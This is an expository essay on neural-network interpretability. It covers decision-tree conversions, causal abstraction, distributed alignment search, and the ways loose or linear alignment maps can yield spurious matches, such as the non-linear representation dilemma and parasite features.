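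Villani and McBurney call these trees "white-box" models that let us fully understand a network's behaviour, though they admit that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. Anyone can follow a single path through the tree, but each path corresponds to one run of the network, as *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Following a path means computing up to 100 weighted sums and checking their signs, which is most of the computation needed to run the network.

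### What the existence of a description shows

The case against treating these conversions as explanations has three premises:

1. The recipe produces a description of the given form for every network.
2. Such a description therefore exists for a network that recognises faces and equally for one with random weights, so its existence gives no information about what either has learned.
3. An explanation of a network's behaviour must give some information about what that network has learned.

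The existence of the description therefore does not explain the network's behaviour. The first premise holds only within the range of each recipe, but those ranges are wide enough for the argument. The third has exceptions, because some behaviour is common to a whole class of networks. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input always follows a straight line beyond the network's last boundary. If we train such a network on y = x², its errors must become very large far from the training data, and we can explain this without knowing its weights. The third premise is much more plausible for behaviour that distinguishes one network from another, which is usually what researchers want to explain.

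The conclusion concerns only the existence of a description, whose contents may still be informative. In the absolute-value network, both units switch at zero, so the tree has only two leaves. Two units with random weights and biases would normally switch at different points and divide the number line into three pieces. The recipe guaranteed a tree, but the small number of leaves results from this network's particular weights and biases.

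Aytekin gives a similar example. He trained a small network to fit y = x² and converted it into a tree with 16 leaves. Eleven of the leaves had contradictory conditions, so no input could reach them. The remaining five covered regions that were not symmetrical around zero, although x² is, so Aytekin concluded that the network had missed the symmetry. He learned this by reading the output of a trivial recipe, so we can't dismiss a description just because a recipe produced it. We should instead judge it by whether it is short enough to read. Measuring this takes some care, because a description's length depends on the language in which we write it.

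Another objection is that even a very long tree can be useful. Suppose an engineer must ensure that a neural network steering a vehicle never turns the wheel beyond some angle. Within each leaf, the output is a weighted sum over a region with flat sides, so standard methods can find its largest value. A computer can check the leaves one at a time and prove that the limit holds everywhere. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) develops ways to convert controllers of this kind into decision trees. Villani and McBurney also use the weighted sum in a leaf to calculate SHAP values, a common measure of how much each input contributed to an output. These values are exact provided that the altered inputs used in the calculation stay in the same region.

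A description can have these benefits without explaining anything. After checking a million leaves, the engineer would know that the vehicle never turns too sharply but might still not know why. Woodward's account gives no reason to prefer the tree either, because the engineer can already use the weights to answer the same what-if questions.

### Furman's definition of a program

If every network is trivially a program, the claim that a particular network has learned a program needs a stricter definition of "program". Furman proposes defining it as a solution composed of simple pieces that each operate on only a few inputs. He bases this on a feature shared by different models of computation. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time. If a single piece could read the whole input, it could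 simply be a lookup table.

He adds that the structure must come from training. Any network's architecture is already a composition of simple operations, and Furman does not count this as a discovery. He compares the architecture to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The learned weights correspond to the configuration.

The requirement about small pieces excludes nothing by itself. Any network's arithmetic can be written as a Boolean circuit whose gates each read one or two bits, and even a lookup table can be built from two-input gates. The definition therefore depends mostly on the requirement that the structure be learned. But a network that has memorised random labels also got its weights from training, and Furman describes the result as a long, complicated program that is effectively a lookup table. On this usage,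 memorising and calculating both count as programs and differ in size.

A commenter named Artemy made a related objection, that a network with its weights is already a program in the sense used by algorithmic information theory. That theory measures complexity by the length of programs, and counts as a program any string that makes a universal computer calculate the function. He suggested that Furman was really talking about simple functions. Furman agreed that a network "already trivially is a program" but said his claim was about the effective program, a level between the parameters and the function. Two FPGA configurations can have the same number of bits even though one leaves most of the chip idle. Similarly, if 60 of a network's 100 hidden units never activate, it behaves like a network with 40. Furman also argued that the function alone is not enough, because two networks that compute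 the same function can respond differently to further training.

This makes the definition more substantial, since a network might have no idle units and no redundancy. We can also apply the few-inputs requirement to pieces larger than gates. In a fully connected layer, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. If there are a thousand of those, the claim that the unit effectively depends on five could easily be false, and researchers can test it. But someone first has to decide what the pieces are, and Furman accepts that neurons may be the wrong choice.

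Furman also acknowledges that he has not solved the problem of matching discrete programs to continuously varying weights. A network's weights could change gradually until the program it implements loses a subroutine. The network's behaviour would change smoothly throughout, with no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. He hopes that singular learning theory, which studies parameter changes that leave behaviour the same, will help to define a space of programs. For now, his description of what researchers are looking for is plausible, but they cannot use it to decide difficult cases.

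Furman gave a stricter requirement in reply to a reader who pointed out that a single Boolean circuit is not a general model of computation, because it accepts inputs of only one length. He answered that the right notion is a uniform family of circuits, in which one procedure generates the circuit for every length. He was settling a technical point, but uniformity also distinguishes a rule from an arrangement of gates. A circuit that adds eight-bit numbers need not contain any method for adding sixteen-bit numbers, whereas schoolbook addition works for numbers of any length.

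### Symbols and their labels

A short program with a few discrete steps may still be hard to understand. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, discusses a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. In the diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of its labels. The mathematics would be the same if "season" and "sprinkler" became random strings of letters, or if the diagram were about how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

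Wentworth sees interpretability as the problem of connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world, and a symbolic model doesn't solve it. If a variable is labelled "tree", someone still has to check that it tracks trees, just as they would for a neuron that seems to respond to trees. Trivial descriptions illustrate his point. Villani and McBurney show that a ReLU network can be rewritten as a theory in propositional logic, but each proposition states only that some weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. A programmer could rename the variable for one of these propositions "tree" without changing any output, and the code would look more like an explanation.

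Wentworth's argument is less convincing if it is meant to show that symbolic models have no advantage. Even with random strings for labels, the diagram shows that the season affects slipperiness only through the wetness of the pavement, so the season would have no effect if the wetness were fixed. A reader can see this at once in a diagram with five variables but probably not in a network with thousands of units. A later comment on Wentworth's post makes a similar point about size. A model that needs five unlabelled parameters for a task is clearly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can probably understand neither model, and it hardly matters that the smaller one consists of symbols.

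## When a network implements a program

Causal abstraction is the main theory of how to check that a program's variables, whatever their labels, correspond to something inside a network. It treats the program and the network as causal systems, and requires interventions on one to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) introduced the most widely used form, constructive abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to neural networks, partly in answer to Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about high-level explanations of trained networks.

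### Two graphs and a translation

We can draw a program as a graph in which each variable is a node, with an arrow from one variable to another if the program uses the first to compute the second. A program that adds three numbers might have nodes for x, y and z, a node for S = x + y, and a node for the output S + z. We can draw a network in the same way, with a node for each activation, though its graph will have far more nodes and arrows.

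A translation connects the two graphs. It gives each program variable its own group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value from that group, and it ignores any activations left over. Let N be the network, P the program and i an intervention on the network, including the choice of input. Let ω(i) be the matching intervention on the program, and let τ be the function that reads the program's variables from the network's activations. The network implements the program under this translation if

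τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(P, ω(i))

for every intervention i that the translation covers, where Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the program.

Setting an activation to an arbitrary number, such as a million, may not correspond to anything in the program. Researchers therefore mostly use interchange interventions, a form of activation patching applied to both the network and the program. They copy values from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input, and the program's resulting output is the one the network should give.

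In an example from Geiger, Lu and colleagues, the base input to an adding network is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Replacing S in the program with its value from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If some group of activations holds x + y, replacing those activations with their values from the source should make the network output 12 too. But one match proves little, because a group that held y + z would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. If the source were (4, 5, 9), a group holding x + y would still give 12, but one holding y + z would give 15. The definition therefore requires a match on every pair of inputs.

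### A network built by hand

The standard example in this literature is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does:

(a = b) = (c = d)

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have used versions of the task to study abstract thought in children and animals, because it asks about a relation between relations. Some researchers argued that the task required symbols and that neural networks would not learn it in a general form.

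The obvious program computes B₁ = (a = b) and B₂ = (c = d), and then C = (B₁ = B₂). Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small ReLU network that implements it for objects written as 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

The second layer also has four:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

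The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

where zero means True and anything above zero means False. (The minus signs are essential. With +0.99 in both places, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer False.)

The translation assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which is True when they are equal, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. It assigns y to C and ignores the second layer. It also discards some detail within the first layer. When a and b differ, (h₁, h₂) can be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and B₁ is False in both cases.

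When the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0), the first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), the second is (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or False. The program also returns False, because the first pair matches and the second does not.

With (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Copying these two values into the base run changes the first layer to (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second to (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum before the final ReLU is −1.98, so the output is 0, which means True. In the program, the same swap sets B₁ to False. B₂ is already False, so the two are equal and C is True. Neither input gives True by itself, so the network cannot have just copied the source's output.

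The output depends only on whether h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are 0 or 1, so four cases cover every interchange intervention on B₁, B₂ or both.

| h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Sum before the final ReLU | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | True | True |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False | False |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | False | False |
| 1 | 1 | −1.98 | True | True |

A program can give all the right answers and still fail this test. Suppose someone claims that h₁ and h₂ store the object a, which the network later compares with b. With the same base and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source, the swap would replace a with 0 in this program, making both pairs unequal and the answer True. But h₁ and h₂ are zero in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing in the network, which still answers False.

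### Why trained networks need new coordinates

Training rarely gives each variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers True if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. All four of its answers are right.

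Suppose we guess that h₁ holds p. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source produces a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs False. The program would output True, because p is now 1 and q was already 1. The guess fails because each unit mixes p with q.

The weights in this network rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. Swapping the first coordinate and then returning to the original units gives (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, so the network now outputs True. The network is the same as before, and only the axes we use to describe its activations are different.

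Researchers call the invertible function that translates activations into new coordinates an alignment map, a term unrelated to AI alignment. Most studies allow only rotations or other linear maps because they assume some form of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, so a weighted sum of activations can measure that property. Early evidence came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

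*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks linearly represent all the features they use, from a weak version, that they linearly represent some of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because showing that one feature isn't represented linearly doesn't rule out the others. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a great deal. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "my piece" and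 "your piece" reached 99%.

Rotations can handle some curved representations. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and a rotation can give the plane containing that circle its own two coordinates. Small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols are a harder case. Each vector's direction encoded a symbol, and its size encoded that symbol's position in the sequence. If the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along a single line, so no rotation can separate them.

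### Learning the rotation

Nobody can find the right rotation of hundreds of activations by eye. Earlier studies tried many groups of neurons in turn, which was slow and could not find variables spread across shared neurons. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns the rotation by gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains networks.

The researcher first chooses a program, a layer and the number of new coordinates, k, for a variable. The method starts from an arbitrary rotation and draws pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, it runs the program with the variable swapped and records the answer. It then swaps the k coordinates in the network:

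new activations = b + R(Rᵀs − Rᵀb)

Here b and s are the layer's activations on the base and source inputs, and R is a matrix whose k columns are directions at right angles. Rᵀb and Rᵀs are the values of the k coordinates in the two runs, so the formula replaces the base's values with the source's and leaves everything else in the layer unchanged. The network finishes its computation from the new activations. If its answer differs from the program's, the method adjusts R slightly to reduce the difference, without changing the network's weights or the program.

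The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the program's. If each base input were also its own source, swapping would change nothing and the score would be ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the equality task, with random lists of numbers as the objects. It answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. They then tested three programs that all solve the task but have different intermediate variables. These are the scores for a network with 16 units per layer, in the largest subspace they tried:

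| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities, (a = b) and (c = d) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only the first equality, (a = b) | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object, a | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The program with both equalities fits the first layer perfectly. The program that stores the first object does not fit any layer, since chance is about 0.5. The network may already have combined the two equalities by the later layers, so the low scores there are not evidence against the program with both equalities. Without a rotation, the best match for that program was much worse. A search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the alignment to individual neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73.

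These scores are probably slightly too high, because each is the best of three attempts and was measured on the data used to learn the rotation. As a check, the team also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it did better when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence that the network implements the program.

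A perfect score can also leave it unclear what a variable contains. In a second experiment, the team tested BERT, a language model from Google, on whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The method found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But within the same coordinates, a further rotation could separate the identities of the two words, with a score of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words. The equality network passed this further check, because the first object's identity could not be found inside its variable for (a = b).

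### What a match establishes

If a network implements a program, we can control the network in the program's terms. To make the equality network treat a matching pair as different, we set the coordinates for B₁ to the values they have for a pair that differs. We can also answer what-if questions, such as what the network would output if it had computed that the second pair was equal. We could do the same with the complete arithmetic, but only if we already knew which combination of activations to change. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the program as a kind of map for controlling the network.

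This kind of control can help explain a large model's failures. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Using distributed alignment search, they found that the model adds ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and later converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the circle in which it represents months. Just before one component in layer 18, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect almost every time. Just after that component, the success rate fell by about 80 points, while the success rate for swapping the answer rose to 100%.

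They then swapped activations between different tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to an unrelated month question, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. They also copied the relevant activations from month questions that the model gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, into an addition problem. In 63% of these swaps the model gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. Many of its mistakes about months therefore seem to come from converting the sum to a month rather than from adding, which its outputs alone could not have shown.

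A match supports such conclusions only for the inputs and interventions researchers have tested. Geiger, Harding and Icard think implementation becomes a good explanation when it also predicts what a system will do in new cases. For example, a child who has learned the equality program for shapes and faces should apply it to arrows without relearning it. Restrictions on the alignment map matter too, because unrestricted maps can match almost any network to any program that solves its task. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found misleading matches even with linear maps.

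### Programs that nearly fit

Few trained networks match a short program exactly, so researchers need to measure how close the match is. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the theory of causal abstraction to programs that only approximate a system. The general version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) requires researchers to choose how to measure the distance between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the distances into one number.

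Beckers and colleagues give the example of a program that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 and 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The program is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations. Its average error is therefore 4.5, and its largest is 10. Their measure uses the largest error, but interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so a score of 99% is compatible with complete failure on a rare kind of input. If that kind of input matters for safety, researchers should test it separately.

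A program can also score highly while specifying little about the computation. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They could find each number separately in the first four layers, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In between, programs that add two numbers first fitted only partly, and the best of them added the first two. The program that adds all three numbers in one step scored perfectly at every layer, but it leaves out the order of the additions, which is what the researchers wanted to know.

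Their solution is to let different programs cover different inputs, and to assign inputs that fit none of them to a program with no intermediate steps. They call an explanation stronger if it covers more inputs with programs that do have intermediate steps. For any score a researcher requires, their method searches for the strongest combination. Strength falls as the required score rises, and the method shows by how much, but it does not determine how much strength is worth giving up for greater accuracy.

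Geiger, Harding and Icard raise a related puzzle. Suppose a network fits the equality program except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. We could write a second program with this exception built into B₂. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second program and not the first. Yet only the first lets us explain the network's wrong answer by saying that it mistakes two different objects for the same one, because under the second program that answer is correct. The first program is also simpler, and may better predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

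The simpler program sometimes seems to explain more, as when Network B, the averaging network for finding the larger of two numbers, fails on very large inputs. A program that listed the wrong outputs would match the network's behaviour more closely, but the simple program, which adds x and y, already explains them once we know the machine's limit on the size of numbers. If a network's exceptions have no such connection to the simple program, omitting them shortens the explanation but leaves them unexplained, and someone looking for the inputs on which the network fails would need the longer program.

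## Why loose matching lets every network implement every program

Causal abstraction can distinguish between programs only if we limit the alignment map, the function that translates activations into a program's variables. Without limits, some map will make a network match almost any program that gives the same outputs. Philosophers met a version of this problem long before causal abstraction was applied to neural networks, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

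### Rocks, walls and automata

An early answer was that an object runs a program if its physical states can be paired with the program's states so that the object goes through them in the right order. Hilary Putnam helped develop this view in the 1960s, but in 1988 he argued that its condition is far too easy to satisfy.

Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. We can define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the program does. The same method works for any other sequence, so the rock runs every simple program of this kind. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the word processor WordStar.

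Geiger, Harding and Icard report that many philosophers concluded from arguments like these that implementation needs stricter criteria, and they describe an influential proposal by David Chalmers. One of his objections was that the rock's mapping covers only what happened, while an object that really runs a program must also follow it in cases that did not occur. If a cloud had passed over, for example, the rock might have entered a fifth state that the mapping does not include.

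Chalmers saw that this was still not enough. If an object contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, the time and the dial setting together identify every history the object could have had, so we can label each history with whatever states we like. He therefore treated a program's state as a list of separate components, like the cells of a computer's memory. He also required the object to divide into a matching set of parts, with causal relations that mirror those among the components.

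Causal abstraction seems to meet both of Chalmers's demands. Interventions test cases that did not occur, and each program variable has its own group of activations. But an alignment map replaces the network's units with new coordinates, and the general definition doesn't require these coordinates to be simple.

### The theorem and its proof

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved what follows from this freedom. Take any network and any program. If five assumptions hold, there is an invertible alignment map under which the network matches the program perfectly on every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

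1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each program variable a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
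5. The network performs the task correctly, so it gives the same outputs as the program on ordinary inputs.

The fifth assumption limits what "every program" means. The theorem implies that a network for adding numbers implements every program for addition that fits inside it, however the program gets its answers, but not that the network implements a chess program.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail in small networks. It fails in Network A, the earlier example, because the network's three units do not preserve the average of its two inputs, so no map, however complicated, can recover the average from them. Larger networks usually keep more information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

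In a simple case of the proof, the layer has two coordinates and the program has one intermediate variable. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, we can map each input's activations to the input's number, repeated in both coordinates. The activations for input 17 become (17, 17), and those for input 42 become (42, 42). We can then compute the program's variable from the first coordinate by looking up the input with that number and running the program on it.

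An interchange intervention copies the first coordinate from the run on input 42 into the run on input 17, which gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We run the program with its variable taken from input 42 and everything else from input 17. If the program returns True, we translate (42, 17) into activations from which the network outputs True. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Changing them slightly leaves the output the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and we can keep the map invertible by giving every mixed pair its own. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry earlier variables forward.

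The map therefore contains a table of the program's answers. The network contributes very little, since it only has to be able to give each answer from some set of activations. Each coordinate works like Chalmers's dial, because it records which input came in and we can label that record however we like. Interventions don't prevent this, because whoever writes the map also decides what each intervention inserts. Sutter and colleagues themselves compare the construction to extreme overfitting.

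### Searching for maps in untrained networks

A map may exist but still be impossible to find. Distributed alignment search starts without a table of answers and learns its map by gradient descent from a limited number of examples. To see how much this matters, Sutter and colleagues replaced the usual rotation with a reversible network, which is a neural network in which every layer can be undone. They could make this map more powerful by adding or widening layers.

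The first experiment used the equality task on two pairs of objects. With rotations, the program that computes both equalities fitted the third layer of a trained network badly, as before. With a ten-layer reversible map, the same program fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer gave evidence about where the network computes its equalities. On a similar task with six objects, one of two candidate programs fitted better with rotations, but both fitted almost perfectly with the reversible map.

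The powerful maps also worked on randomly initialised networks, which had learned nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy on the equality task exceeded 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained network doesn't perform the task and so violates the fifth assumption.

The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The proposed program has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it returns the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models, which are open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and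 410 million parameters, learn the task. Yet with a reversible map, all four models matched the program perfectly before any training.

For the largest model, the team also varied the map. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only started to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. Maps of one or two layers did worse at first but eventually reached a perfect match. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy improved. The method can therefore detect that training reduced how complicated the map had to be, but the eight-layer map's high scores alone would not have shown this.

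No map worked for the program whose proposed variable in the equality network was the identity of the first object. The score stayed near 50% even with the reversible map. Further measurements suggested that the network's activations still distinguish the first object, so the low score should not be counted as loose matching correctly rejecting a false program. In the trained network, inputs that agree on both equalities can lie very close together even when their objects differ, and the reversible map was probably not powerful enough to separate them.

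A search can also fail because it was stopped too early. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the error of the map stopped falling between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps of the search and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who gave up after 5,000 steps would have reported that the model did not implement the program. With powerful maps, then, a score may reflect only the length of the search if it is low, or the power of the map if it is high.

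Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow any map, the test rules out almost nothing, but if they allow only linear maps, they will miss variables that a network stores in some other form. The sequence-copying networks, for example, encode a symbol's position by the size of a vector.

### How a linear map can join unrelated features

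*Parasite Features*, which Sutter later published with a partly different team, shows that linear maps can also mislead, though less drastically than a map that contains a table of answers. This weakens the case for linear maps as a compromise.

The paper's main example is a deliberately absurd claim that a language model makes the verb plural when the subject is female, so that "the man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" leads to "are". In English, the verb depends on the number of the subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", and no competent model uses gender instead. But we could give a normal model an extra neuron whose value is −1 for a male subject and +1 for a female one. With no outgoing weights, the neuron would not change the model's outputs.

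We can plot each sentence by two numbers, the value of the extra neuron and the model's position along a direction that controls the verb. In this example, a negative position gives a singular verb and a positive one gives a plural. Both subjects are singular, so "man" might be at (−1, −0.5) and "woman" at (1, −0.5). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a new, diagonal coordinate. Copying that coordinate from "woman" to "man" moves "man" to (0, 0.5). The second number is now positive, so the model continues with "are".

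The intervention matches the absurd program's prediction because it reads the subject's gender from a neuron that does nothing and uses the result to change the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the combined coordinate a parasite feature. It needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output. Real models contain many directions of both kinds, so neither has to be artificial.

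The formula for a swap shows why linear maps in general make this easier than rotations do. For a single coordinate it is

new activations = b + (r · (s − b)) w

where b and s are the activations on the base and source inputs, r is the direction from which the map reads, and w is the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same, so the map has to compromise between gender and verb number, as the diagonal did. A general linear map can read gender alone and write a change in verb number as large as it needs to be.

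Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart, relative to the change needed along the steering direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify the difference between two inputs, so the groups must be further apart.

Their experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied a linear transformation to just two coordinates. They measured success by how much a swap changed the odds of the predicted verb form against the other one. In Qwen2-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best swap of gender multiplied the odds by about 17, compared with about 8 for rotations alone. In GPT-2 medium, an older model, rotations did slightly better than the more flexible maps, at about 13 against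 12. For comparison, the swap for genuine number agreement in a Pythia model with a billion parameters multiplied the odds by about 74. The spurious effects are weaker, but still large enough that a researcher who had not deliberately chosen an absurd program might well have published them as real findings.

The same thing can happen with a plausible program. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a published benchmark for interpretability methods, is that it uses a carry, as in schoolbook addition. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the last digits add up to 11, but none in 18 + 11. If the model does use a carry, copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. This variable had not been found with rotations, but the slightly more flexible maps gave coordinates in layer 20 that behaved as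 predicted.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these coordinates when it adds. Removing them reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is good but not conclusive evidence against the carry, since language models can partly compensate for a missing component.

In a second, stronger check, the team trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time. No method of addition has a carry worth 7, so a high score for a carry worth 10 is weak evidence that the model uses one. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a form that linear maps cannot find.

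Parasite features extend an earlier argument about "interpretability illusions". As Sutter and colleagues recount it, Makelov and others showed in 2024 that a swap can combine a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one, which affects the output but is normally inactive. Wu and others replied that using a direction with no effect is not always a fault, because a genuine representation may lie partly along one. Sutter and colleagues argue that the fault is joining two directions that the model does not itself connect. This seems right, but they have no general definition of when two directions are unconnected. We know from grammar that gender and verb number should be unconnected, but we have no such knowledge in advance for a carry in addition, and researchers need the method most in cases like that.

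### Restricting the map or charging for it

The most common response is still to limit maps to rotations, which excludes the worst cases. But this limit is an assumption about how networks store information, so a study that relies on it cannot also test it. In the Pythia results, rotations followed the model's own performance much more closely than reversible maps did, which suggests that the model represents the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task itself.

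Another response is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers have already had this argument about probes, the small models that predict some property from a network's activations. A large probe can learn to work out a sentence's grammar itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network, while a small probe may miss information that is there. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. The following year, Pimentel and others suggested measuring the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and Voita and Titov suggested scoring probes by description length. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, researchers never agreed on a rule, and alignment maps have reopened the dispute.

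It makes sense to penalise complex maps, because the map is part of the explanation. Nobody can use the program to predict or control the network without it. The program for indirect object identification takes two lines, but the map that matched it to the untrained Pythia models was an eight-layer neural network, which needs explaining as much as the original network did.

A map should be penalised for the length of its description rather than for being nonlinear. The map for the sequence-copying networks is nonlinear, but it can be described in one sentence. This penalty would do little to exclude parasite features, however, because the map that joins gender to verb number is only a rotation and a small adjustment.

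### Testing on new inputs

The map in the proof depends on knowing every input in advance, so one test is to try a learned map on inputs that weren't used to learn it. The main Pythia experiment tested the map on new sentences, but with names it had already been trained on. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for learning and testing, the match with the untrained 410-million-parameter model collapsed, even with a reversible map, so the map had evidently depended on particular names. The fully trained model still matched the program perfectly with the reversible map and fairly well with a rotation.

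This is the most encouraging result in either paper, because it separates a network that learned the task from one that did not. But *Parasite Features* contains a case that passes the same kind of test. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" was positive or negative. The judgement should depend on the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable that made it depend on the noun instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They found one and tested it on nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in the search. Replacing a food word's value with an entertainment word's, or the reverse, still multiplied the odds of the predicted judgement by about 37.

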